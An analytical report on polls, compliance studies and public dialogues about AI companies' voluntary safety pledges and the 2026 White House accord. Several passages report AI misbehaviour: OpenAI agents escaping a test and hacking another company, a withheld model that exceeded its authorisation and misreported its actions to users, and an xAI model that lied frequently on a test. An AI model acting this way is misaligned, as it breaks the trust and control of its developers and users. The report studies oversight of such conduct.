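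In the survey, 33% had no view about the proposals, and 35% were not sure whether the government or the companies should generally have the final say in a safety dispute, while 49% chose the government and 16% the companies. Yet the same sample supported making companies publish their safety-test results by 89% to 11%, with nobody unsure. The published answers to that question are four degrees of support and opposition that add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they didn't know. Independent review before release had the same 89% to 11% support. Most Americans probably do favour both measures, but some of that 89% must be people who would have chosen "not sure" if they could.

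### The accord of 29 September 2026

Pressure for a bigger gesture grew over the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September several AI leaders called for slower development. On 29 September, President Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with six of them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) named the six in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

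The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it is 308 words long. Press accounts describe its four measures slightly differently, but put together they come to roughly this:

- The company puts "robust internal controls" in place, to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
- It sets up internal teams to monitor its own progress.
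- It hires an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
- It forms a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Trump was the one who called them "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he said the executives' companies would be at stake if something went wrong and that they would be "policing each other". He also talked about setting up a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The accord's text leaves room for later legislation, with a sentence suggesting that it "may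 make sense" to turn the measures into law eventually.

The accord carries no fine, so only the risk to their reputations pushes companies to comply. The external auditor could add to that pressure by making it more likely that someone notices a failure. But the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the press accounts don't mention any duty to publish them, so the public might learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

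Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the accord's measures. This makes compliance more likely, since the companies have less to change, but compliance would also be less of an achievement.

### Polls just before and just after the accord

Quinnipiac University published its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, the day after the signing. The poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. By 86% to 9%, people supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

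Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports in its last line that Quinnipiac interviewed its 1,202 respondents from 24 to 27 September. The accord did not become public until two days later, so none of them could have known what it would contain. The article gives the dates accurately, but it describes the accord just before giving the figure on trust, and a hurried reader could easily think the poll came after the accord.

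The poll still shows the opinion that the accord had to win over, and it allows a comparison between what people supported and what the companies offered. The accord does provide for an independent external auditor, but that auditor checks whether the company's own controls are working. Quinnipiac's respondents endorsed independent standards and a requirement that companies meet them, so someone who gave that answer would probably find the accord inadequate on both counts. At least 10% of Americans (86 plus 24, minus 100) trusted the leaders to some degree and still wanted the requirement. As in 2023, that is at least about two in five of those who expressed trust.

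Two other September polls took place before the accord:

- The Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults finished on 20 September. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and that many people doubted the companies' ability to regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.
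- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The table sets the main results on companies and their motives side by side. Only one of them is about keeping a promise.

| Poll | When people answered | What they judged | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 16–18 June 2023 | Whether they trust AI developers to act responsibly | 15% | 83% |
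| Ipsos | 24 July 2023 | Whether they trust tech companies to uphold their commitment | 48% | 42% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | Whom the industry's proposed rules mainly serve | 9% (the public) | 43% (the companies) |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | 24% | 74% |

These numbers don't show a trend because they are answers to different questions. Comparing 48% in July 2023 with the later 24% would make trust appear to have collapsed, while comparing 15% in June 2023 with the same 24% would make it appear to have recovered.

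No poll asking about the accord by name had come to light by early December 2026, though one may exist. The closest substitute is an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, two weeks after the president and six industry leaders had presented the accord as an answer to public worries. Two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Even among Republicans, 54% said the government was doing too little.

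They didn't necessarily reject the accord. Some may never have heard of it, just as most people had not heard of the 2023 commitments three days after the companies made them. Others may have liked it and wanted a law as well.

Polls on Trump's handling of AI allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after the accord. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, finishing the day before the signing. Some 31% approved, according to Arab48's *وادي السيليكون يرحّب بـ"رقابة ذاتية" على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), and 67% disapproved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the October poll, 30% approved and two-thirds disapproved. The margin of error on the change in approval is no more than about 4 points, so the polls should have picked up any large improvement in people's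 opinion of the president's AI policy due to the accord.

The matching presidential approval figures are weak evidence of how the public received the accord. Approval of a president depends on many things besides one agreement, and different pollsters can get different answers to similar questions. In the same two polls, the share who trusted neither party on AI was 39% in September and 49% in October, and it would be rash to attribute that difference to the accord. The match in approval could be partly luck. At most, it suggests that the accord did not visibly change many minds in its first two weeks.

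### The evidence in favour of pledges

Some results suggest that the public wants companies to take a large share of the work. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 51% said this of the federal government and 39% of state governments. The industry's lead over the federal government is small enough to be chance, but the result still differs sharply from polls that make people choose between the two, which find large majorities for government. The Fox poll did not make voters choose, and many evidently thought both should do a lot.

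Many of the 54% of voters who gave the industry a great deal of responsibility also wanted prompt federal action. In the same poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, so at least 31% of voters (54 plus 77, minus 100) held both views. The 54% therefore should not be counted as votes for self-regulation. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous. A voter may mean that companies should be in charge of safety or that they should take the blame when something goes wrong, and the second meaning fits well with fines.

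In June 2023, Ipsos asked people who should be most responsible for particular AI problems. For ensuring that AI software gives accurate results, 38% picked companies and 14% the government. For preventing AI from spreading misinformation, 26% picked companies and 28% the government, and the split was similarly close on discrimination. Around a third of people were unsure. People seem most willing to leave a matter to companies when it concerns product quality. Ipsos did not report a question on dangerous capabilities, so it is unclear whether people would leave those to companies too.

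The accord's signers defended it at the White House. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. Huang said innovation and safety did not conflict, because companies are also inventing technology that makes AI safer, and that developers were "moving together as one". If developers were moving together, that would answer the objection that competition erodes voluntary commitments. Trump argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. Amodei was more guarded and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

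Some people who had not taken part also supported the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including finding better ways to make models safe. Founders and investors in San Francisco were also enthusiastic, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, but some of them welcomed the higher profits they expected from light regulation, so their approval does not show that a sceptical public would agree.

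David Robinson, who had resigned shortly before as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the same article. He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. That pace supports Karnofsky's argument for commitments that companies can revise quickly, but it also gives companies many more chances to cut corners and everyone else less time to notice.

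Of the signers' arguments, Zuckerberg's fits public opinion best. In July 2023, a clear majority supported each of the pledges in the poll, 69% thought that keeping the commitments would make a good future more likely, and 71% wanted Congress to make them law. Many people apparently saw the pledges as a reasonable first step and wanted legislation to follow. If opinion hasn't changed, the sentence about codifying the accord may be its most popular part. It is also the least definite, because its wording is only that codifying the measures "may make sense".

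### Seoul, the EU code and single companies' frameworks

All of these results come from the United States, and none of them concerns the other well-known pledges. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce enough. Companies have since signed the EU's code of practice, and several have revised their own frameworks. The public may have responded differently to these later commitments than to the White House ones, so any claim about its response would need support from polls on them.

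Verasight's June 2026 poll comes closest to a result about a single company. Asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe, 14% of adults picked Anthropic, 30% picked the government, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Because the question was about who should judge a model's safety, it can't show whether people expect Anthropic to follow its own framework. A person might be sure that the company will run every test it has promised and still prefer somebody else to decide whether the model passed.

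The 56% is probably the more important figure. If most people have no view on whom to believe about one company's model, it is unlikely that many have a view of that company's framework, a long technical document that few of them will ever have seen. Most people may neither trust nor distrust pledges of this kind, because they don't know the pledges exist.

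## Checking whether pledges were kept, and whether trust followed

Americans were divided in July 2023 over whether technology companies would keep their AI commitments. Their record since then is mixed, and in many cases outsiders can't tell what the companies did. Pollsters tracked public feeling about AI through the incidents of 2026, but those trends can't show whether a kept or broken promise changed anyone's trust.

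### How researchers scored the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House text, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations and whether it restricts access to model weights to staff who need it.

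A company earned a point only if its own published documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half, so the scores depended a good deal on interpretation. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

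OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Apple scored lowest, with 4 points, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

### One commitment worked through

Under the fourth commitment, companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. It has two indicators. One is whether the company set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses. The other is whether it added its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security flaws. Five companies show how the scoring worked:

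| Company | New bounty or prize | AI in existing programme | Score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 100% | An invite-only bounty for model safety problems, later expanded |
| Google | No | Yes | 50% | An existing programme extended to generative AI |
| Cohere | No | No | 0% | An invite-only programme, with too little information to assess it |
| Apple | No | No | 0% | A programme extended to Apple's computing system but not to its AI |
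| IBM | No | No | 0% | No relevant evidence |

Apple, Cohere and IBM each scored zero, but the scores mean different things. Apple seems not to have kept its promise. Cohere may have kept its promise but published too little to earn the point. Either could be true of IBM.

Google's 50% is also debatable, because the two indicators look like two ways of giving outsiders the same incentive. If meeting either one earned full marks, eight of the 16 companies would have kept this commitment and the average would rise from 34% to 50%.

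### What the scores can and cannot show

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For the other seven, a company could do everything it promised, disclose nothing and score zero. Companies sometimes have a good reason not to disclose, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights might help a thief. Weight security had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The figures differ because Palantir has a score of zero in the first and full marks in the second.

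A company that promised to report publicly breaks that promise by not publishing, so low scores on public reporting are more damaging than low scores on other pledges. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. All 16 had described what their models could do, but companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway.

High scores also need careful reading. Anthropic's flagship model did not produce sound or images, so the researchers gave the company all four points for labelling such content. Without those points, Anthropic would score 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. IBM benefited in the same way and would fall from 53% to 46%. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undercut it. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting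 children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

An average of 53% therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored better because their practices were already closer to the commitments.

The paper's main criticism is that nobody was responsible for monitoring the commitments the White House announced or telling the public what had happened. Some companies said they had complied, but the researchers disagreed with several of these claims. Salesforce, for example, credited itself for a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did about each part. Anthropic already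 had a web page matching its commitments to its actions. The researchers praise it as a model, though it is still the company's own account.

This matters for trust because earning public trust was one of the commitments' stated aims. To base that trust on evidence, a member of the public would have had to go through hundreds of documents, much as the researchers did. Very few people can have done so, and most Americans had not heard of the commitments when Ipsos asked about them. Their doubts were reasonable, given how little anyone could verify, but they were not a response to the companies' record. Ipsos also asked about "tech companies" as a group, and a single answer could not fit companies whose scores ranged from 13% to 83%.

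### The Seoul commitments

One of the promises companies made at Seoul in 2024, to publish a safety framework, is much easier to check. Sixteen companies signed up at first and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing of the kind, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something related but narrower.

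The signatories had to publish a framework and also define the level of risk at which they would hold a model back, which was harder. When the frameworks were due, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's 34% was the top grade. The grades measure how good the plans are by the standards of industries with decades of practice, so a company could get a low grade even if it followed its plan perfectly. Many commitments were also too vague for outsiders to determine whether the company had kept them, which is more troubling for anyone deciding whom to trust.

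A reviewer who grades a framework's commitments directly has to interpret them, so two reviewers may reach different verdicts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses a partial remedy, which is to turn each commitment into *controls*, specific procedures that a reviewer can check. In an invented example, "we will secure our most capable models" might become "two named employees must approve any copying of the weights". A reviewer could look for the approvals, but someone would still have to judge whether that control is strong enough.

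### Missed and disputed commitments

One of the clearest failures to keep a pledge was at xAI. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher that draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, reports that xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months late. Under the framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This case may look so bad because a numerical limit is easier to check than a vaguer promise.

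It is less clear whether Google kept its commitment in February 2026. Its framework commits it to new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". That month it released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult test, up from 31.1% for the previous model. Google first told the Midas Project that the older evaluations applied, then added that it had carried out more. If so, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the system, but it gave the public no way to know this at the time.

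That same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving or working against its developers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disagreed but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

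By then California's SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its framework, so the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law as well as its own commitment. But the law had not made that commitment any clearer, and a regulator would have to decide what it meant before penalising OpenAI for ignoring it.

The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at "Critical", the top risk level in its framework, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models had reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute, because it mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the incident might not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did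 not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

### Kept and withdrawn commitments

Within two weeks of that report, OpenAI supplied perhaps the best evidence so far that a voluntary commitment can restrain a company. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra, and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a step the framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, which the company had never given a model before.

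The decision probably required a commercial sacrifice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic was insisting it did not need to slow down and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Keeping a promise is better evidence of trustworthiness when it requires a sacrifice.

But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and then judged that its new safeguards were good enough for release. After the July incident, it had paused only some of its frontier training, for two weeks. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and a large training run restarted on 28 August. The framework allows development to resume once the company has specified suitable safeguards, so OpenAI may well have complied, but outsiders have little evidence beyond its own account.

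On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Holding back a finished model is a serious step, and it fits what the company had led people to expect. But Jain cited OpenAI's "extremely high bar" for safety rather than a particular clause of its framework, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the published rules. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so a company has a commercial reason to hold it back.

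Anthropic has both kept commitments and withdrawn them. Its original policy required stricter safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and the company introduced these safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better ways of blocking dangerous content. It also says it applied the safeguards even when tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

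In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. It presented the change as one made before it reached the capability levels at which the safeguards would be hardest to provide. By that account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due. That is more honest than ignoring the promise, but little comfort to anyone who had relied on it, since a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is difficult. Anthropic replaced some hard commitments with public goals and grades its own progress on them. It also now publishes regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

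The case against the old promise is stronger than it may appear. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But a company that has to stop when its own test shows danger has a motive to make the test lenient or interpret the results in its own favor. Gallagher concludes instead that someone other than the company should write the standards.

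She also points out that Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. If she is right, the commitments California can enforce are weaker than Anthropic's voluntary ones. Anthropic lists four versions of its voluntary policy taking effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so anyone checking compliance has to know which version applied at the time.

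These cases can't reliably show how often companies keep their promises. Watchdogs look for breaches, evidence of kept commitments comes mostly from the companies themselves, and news outlets seldom report that a company ran a test it had promised to run.

### Did opinion move after the summer of 2026?

A good way to test whether trust follows behaviour would be to ask people the same question before and after a company kept or broke a promise. The Reuters/Ipsos polls look promising for this because they have included the same question about AI's effect on society since March 2026. The Straits Times reported that 39% of respondents in the September poll saw a negative impact, up from 36% in August and the highest figure so far.

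That rise is too small to rely on. The September poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin on the change between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A 3-point margin implies an effective sample of about 1,070 people, and each poll would have needed about 2,000 for a 3-point change to be distinguishable from chance.

The August poll also cannot serve as the "before" measurement, because OpenAI had already disclosed its agents' break-in in July. Between the two polls, AI leaders called for slower development, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over the danger to humanity, and OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying Astra. Even a large change in opinion would have had several possible causes, including a company doing what it had promised.

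Adding a later poll would make the series even harder to interpret. In October, 57% of Americans told ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good, according to The Pulse of NH. Almost everyone in that poll picked a side, while half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents in September gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. The negative share of all respondents was 18 points higher in October than in September (57% compared with 39%), but among those who picked a side it was 20 points lower (58% compared with 78%, or 39 out of 50). Neither difference is sound evidence that hostility to AI rose or fell.

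Even a perfect record of how worry about AI changed over time would not show how trust in promises changed. Worry depends partly on how dangerous people think AI is, and news that a company has kept its word can make AI seem more dangerous. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the highest risk level and that it had delayed the model as a result. A reader who believed both statements could reasonably have become more worried about AI and more confident that OpenAI follows its framework. Companies that keep promises to disclose accidents will have a similar effect. Worry can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety pledges, such as job losses. In the October poll, 65% of Americans thought there was a high risk that AI would eliminate large numbers of jobs.

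The September finding that 73% worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm is more relevant, because it concerns the companies. But people could have this worry even about a company that kept all its promises, if they thought it had promised too little. The finding was also reported without an earlier result for comparison, so it can't show whether the summer's events changed how many people worried.

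A better test would adapt Ipsos' July 2023 question to one company and one promise, such as OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level. Pollsters would ask people whether they expected the company to keep that promise. After the promise had been tested, they would repeat the question and ask people whether they had heard the outcome. If expectations changed only among those who had heard, that would be decent evidence that trust had followed the company's conduct, though people who follow AI news may differ from everyone else in other ways.

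## What people say in public dialogues

Polls show that most people want binding AI rules but reveal little about why. Someone who ticks "required review" may distrust companies' motives, want somebody to complain to, or think it sounds sensible. In public dialogues, researchers can ask people their reasons over a few hours of discussion. In British dialogues, people have mostly said that companies with a profit to make shouldn't check their own work, and that regulators need the power to do more than advise. They have also doubted that the law can keep up with AI.

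In a *public dialogue*, recruited members of the public receive information and take part in a structured discussion of a policy question before giving their views. In a *deliberative poll*, participants also fill in a questionnaire before and after the discussion, so organisers can measure how far opinions moved. Focus groups are usually shorter and involve less briefing.

### How a dialogue is run

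In September 2024, Cambridge University's AI initiative, ai@cam, held two one-day dialogues on AI in public services, one in Cambridge and one in Liverpool. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes how the research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran them.

A recruitment firm found 42 people, 21 for each city, and 40 attended. Each participant received £180, which helps to attract people who wouldn't otherwise give up a day for AI policy. The firm looked for a range of ages, incomes and ethnic backgrounds, and of knowledge and hopes about AI. But only two of the 42 recruits were 65 or over, compared with nearly one in five people in the UK.

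Recruitment matters because people who volunteer tend to have strong views or something at stake. The MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, invited anyone interested to comment on the regulation of AI in healthcare and received 761 responses. Of the patients and members of the public who replied, 77% thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report*. These percentages can't be generalised beyond the people who replied.

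Before the Cambridge and Liverpool workshops, participants watched a short video introduction to AI. There they sat in groups of seven or eight, each with at least one AI specialist to answer questions, and discussed two areas of policy, such as health and policing. They did not discuss what should happen for AI to benefit the public until the last hour, which is when they made most of their comments about regulators.

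The agency recorded and transcribed the conversations. The facilitators read the transcripts and met twice to review their findings. Their report uses phrases such as "many participants" rather than percentages, so readers must rely on the facilitators' judgement of what was common and what was important.

### What small groups can and can't show

Conversation exposes misunderstandings that a poll would miss. In a British government study of 35 people, participants often took "governance" to mean legislation, but the researchers meant a company's internal arrangements. If those participants had agreed in a poll that AI companies need "strong governance", they would have been counted as supporting internal arrangements they hadn't considered.

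Small groups are bad at measuring how common a view is, but much better at turning up the reasons for it. If 25 out of 35 people favoured fines, the margin of error would be about ±15 percentage points even for a random sample, and people in the same group also influence each other. But if one in ten members of the public would give a particular reason for wanting enforcement, the chance that none of 35 randomly chosen people would give it is 0.9³⁵, or under 3%. A dialogue therefore can't rank the common reasons, but it will probably turn up most of them, provided that people feel able to voice them.

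The materials given to participants can shape their answers. At the start of the Cambridge and Liverpool workshops, many participants brought up job losses without prompting. The organisers then gave them lists of problems in public services, such as overwork and staff shortages, and the conversation moved away from jobs. Anyone who read only the final themes might conclude that unemployment was a minor worry.

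Surveys that brief their respondents have the same problem. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, told respondents that some AI programs had given incorrect information, treated groups in a biased way and "violated regulations, though they were not instructed to do so". Its director concluded that the public was wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. All those failures have happened, but people who have just read about them may be warier than the rest of the public.

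Sponsors also choose the question. *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. *AI Wearables*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one run with Meta that asked 550 people in the United States and India about user controls and what society expects of devices such as smart glasses. In a company-backed forum on AI agents, the lab found that people were open to riskier uses if they had safeguards such as approving an action before the agent completed it. A company can reasonably ask which product features would reassure its customers, but people who spend a day discussing product features will mostly recommend product features. Their silence about fines doesn't mean they think fines are unnecessary.

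Public bodies also have interests. The director of ai@cam, which commissioned the Cambridge and Liverpool workshops, was one of the ten listed speakers. All ten worked at universities, so none was there to represent the companies that participants later criticised.

### What reassured people in the British study of AI assurance

*Assurance* means testing, auditing or certifying a system and telling others the result. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how the public interprets claims about assurance. A unit in the UK's science and technology department commissioned the study to learn how to talk about assurance in a way that would "enable justified public trust". The researchers did not ask participants whether checks should be voluntary or compulsory, so any evidence the study offers on enforcement is incidental.

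The 35 participants each attended two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. The first covered AI in general, what made people trust other products, and their initial reactions to assurance. In the second, the researchers presented particular terms alongside four uses of AI: driverless cars, personalised healthcare, lesson planning and unlocking a phone by facial recognition. They then rated how reassuring participants had found each term. The main ratings were:

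| Term | How reassuring | What participants made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Legally compliant | High | Official but clear, though companies might find ways round the law |
| Safety testing | High | Easy to picture, like seat belts and airbags |
| Validation | High | A formal and independent check |
| Risk assessment | High | Familiar from work, but who would carry it out? |
| Audit | Medium | Thorough and regular, with no hint of who does it |
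| Performance testing | Medium | Something companies do to improve their products |
| Impact assessment | Medium | Probably the developer checking that the product works |
| Compliance audit | Low | Vague jargon |
| Conformity assessment | Low | Conformity to what? |
| Formal verification | Low | Jargon, with no explanation of how anyone verifies safety |
| Bias audit | Low | Unclear what the audit would involve |

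For anyone interested in enforcement, the most useful result is that participants liked the term "legally compliant" but took little comfort from "compliance audit", even though an audit is one of the main ways to find out whether a company is complying with the law. One woman said that with legal compliance "we have the back-up of the law if things go wrong". "Conformity assessment", the EU AI Act's name for the check that high-risk systems must pass, gave them equally little comfort.

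A government that wants the public to feel protected might therefore do better to announce that the law requires something than to describe its inspections. But the phrase people found reassuring would sound just as good if no inspections took place. This is a problem by O'Neill's standard of placing trust where it is deserved, because people can't tell from the phrase whether anyone checks.

The ratings are the researchers' summaries of what the groups said, and Thinks doesn't report how many people held each view. The report also pairs the regulatory terms with facial recognition on phones, which participants already considered low-risk. "Legally compliant" might reassure them less about a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The comparison with "compliance audit" is fairer because that term came with the same example. The explanation of "validation" mentioned an independent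 check, so participants may have liked the independence rather than the word.

Participants raised independence throughout the discussions, and cared at least as much about who did the checking as about what was checked. They thought developers had a financial interest in passing their own products, so they wanted an independent body with technical expertise to check them. This made them suspicious of some neutral-sounding terms. Many assumed that developers carried out "impact assessments" themselves. "Trusted third party" didn't reassure them either, because they couldn't tell whether it meant an independent body or another business. They judged certification by similar standards, and some doubted that the government was competent to provide it.

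Participants described AI as a "Wild West" with few controls, and some wondered whether assurance would always be catching up, even with a suitable checker. They also worried that developers would stay ahead of the law, and some weren't sure that Britain had any AI laws to comply with. So people can find the phrase "legally compliant" reassuring and still doubt that the law works very well. A poll that recorded only that reassurance would overstate their confidence.

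Participants wanted little detail. When choosing ordinary products, they relied on shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation or a certification mark. Some did ask for more information about the AI checks, but the dialogue itself created this demand. Thinks points out that the requests came after long discussion of the terms, and that the same people already used facial recognition or Alexa without that information.

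The shortcuts partly support both sides of the argument about enforcement. Participants were more inclined to trust companies with a strong commercial presence in the UK or the European Union, because they knew that products there had to meet laws and standards. Enforcement was already increasing these people's trust, even though they didn't see it happen. But they also trusted famous brands. One man said that if he bought a phone from a brand he trusted, it wouldn't occur to him to doubt it. A company with a valuable name can apparently earn that confidence without a new law, and it has a lot to lose by breaking a promise.

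How much the checks mattered depended on how dangerous people thought the product was. They didn't need to hear about assurance for facial recognition on phones because they assumed a major company had tested it. For driverless cars, hearing about assurance often wasn't enough. Participants understood safety testing and rated it highly, but one man worried about a glitch on the motorway, and some said they would consider using such a car only after extensive public use had shown it to be safe.

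If people react to advanced AI as they did to driverless cars, a legal duty to test may do little to increase their trust in the product, even if they fully believe that the tests happen. Waiting to see what happens to other people is also less useful for a model that might cause a catastrophe, because those who wait are exposed to the risk too.

### Regulators with the power to act

The Cambridge and Liverpool participants went further than those in the Thinks study and described the regulator they wanted. All the groups expressed low trust in the national government and the technology industry. They wanted an independent body in each sector, with seats for government, developers, universities, charities and ordinary citizens, including young people. Harris and colleagues report that participants hoped regulators could "impose and enforce restrictions and not just provide guidelines". Many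 also wanted strong laws and penalties.

In these workshops, people who distrusted both ministers and companies asked for a body that neither would control. This helps to explain why many people in polls want more regulation from a government they don't trust to regulate. A poll whose only options are "government" and "companies" can't record a preference for an independent body.

Participants had particular offences in mind, though. They wanted to stop companies from using public-service data for commercial gain, and to make sure that money saved through AI went back into services. One person in Cambridge said, "it's not the Terminator we should be scared of, it's the big companies". People who want penalties for misusing patients' records would probably also want them for skipping a dangerous-capability test, but nobody asked participants about that.

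The participants were also open to softer measures. They wanted their regulators to be responsible for a code of ethics and developers to be involved for their technical knowledge. A defender of voluntary commitments could accept much of this, as long as companies helped to write the standards, but would object to regulators having the power to enforce them.

Earlier research had similar findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, reviewed 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative exercises, six sets of interviews or focus groups and one study by peer researchers. In *What do the public think about AI?*, Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) concluded that this evidence consistently showed a demand for independent regulation with "teeth".

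The evidence of public support is broader for independent oversight than for penalties. Several projects found support for independent oversight, including a national survey in which more people chose an independent regulator than chose companies or the government as best placed to ensure that AI is used safely. Only one group explicitly called for penalties. This was the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which considered technologies such as facial recognition and wanted penalties in proportion to the seriousness of the breach. The institute convened that council and ran, alone or with a partner, three of the other four projects that the review names in this part of its argument. It has also long argued for public involvement in AI regulation, so independent replications would be welcome.

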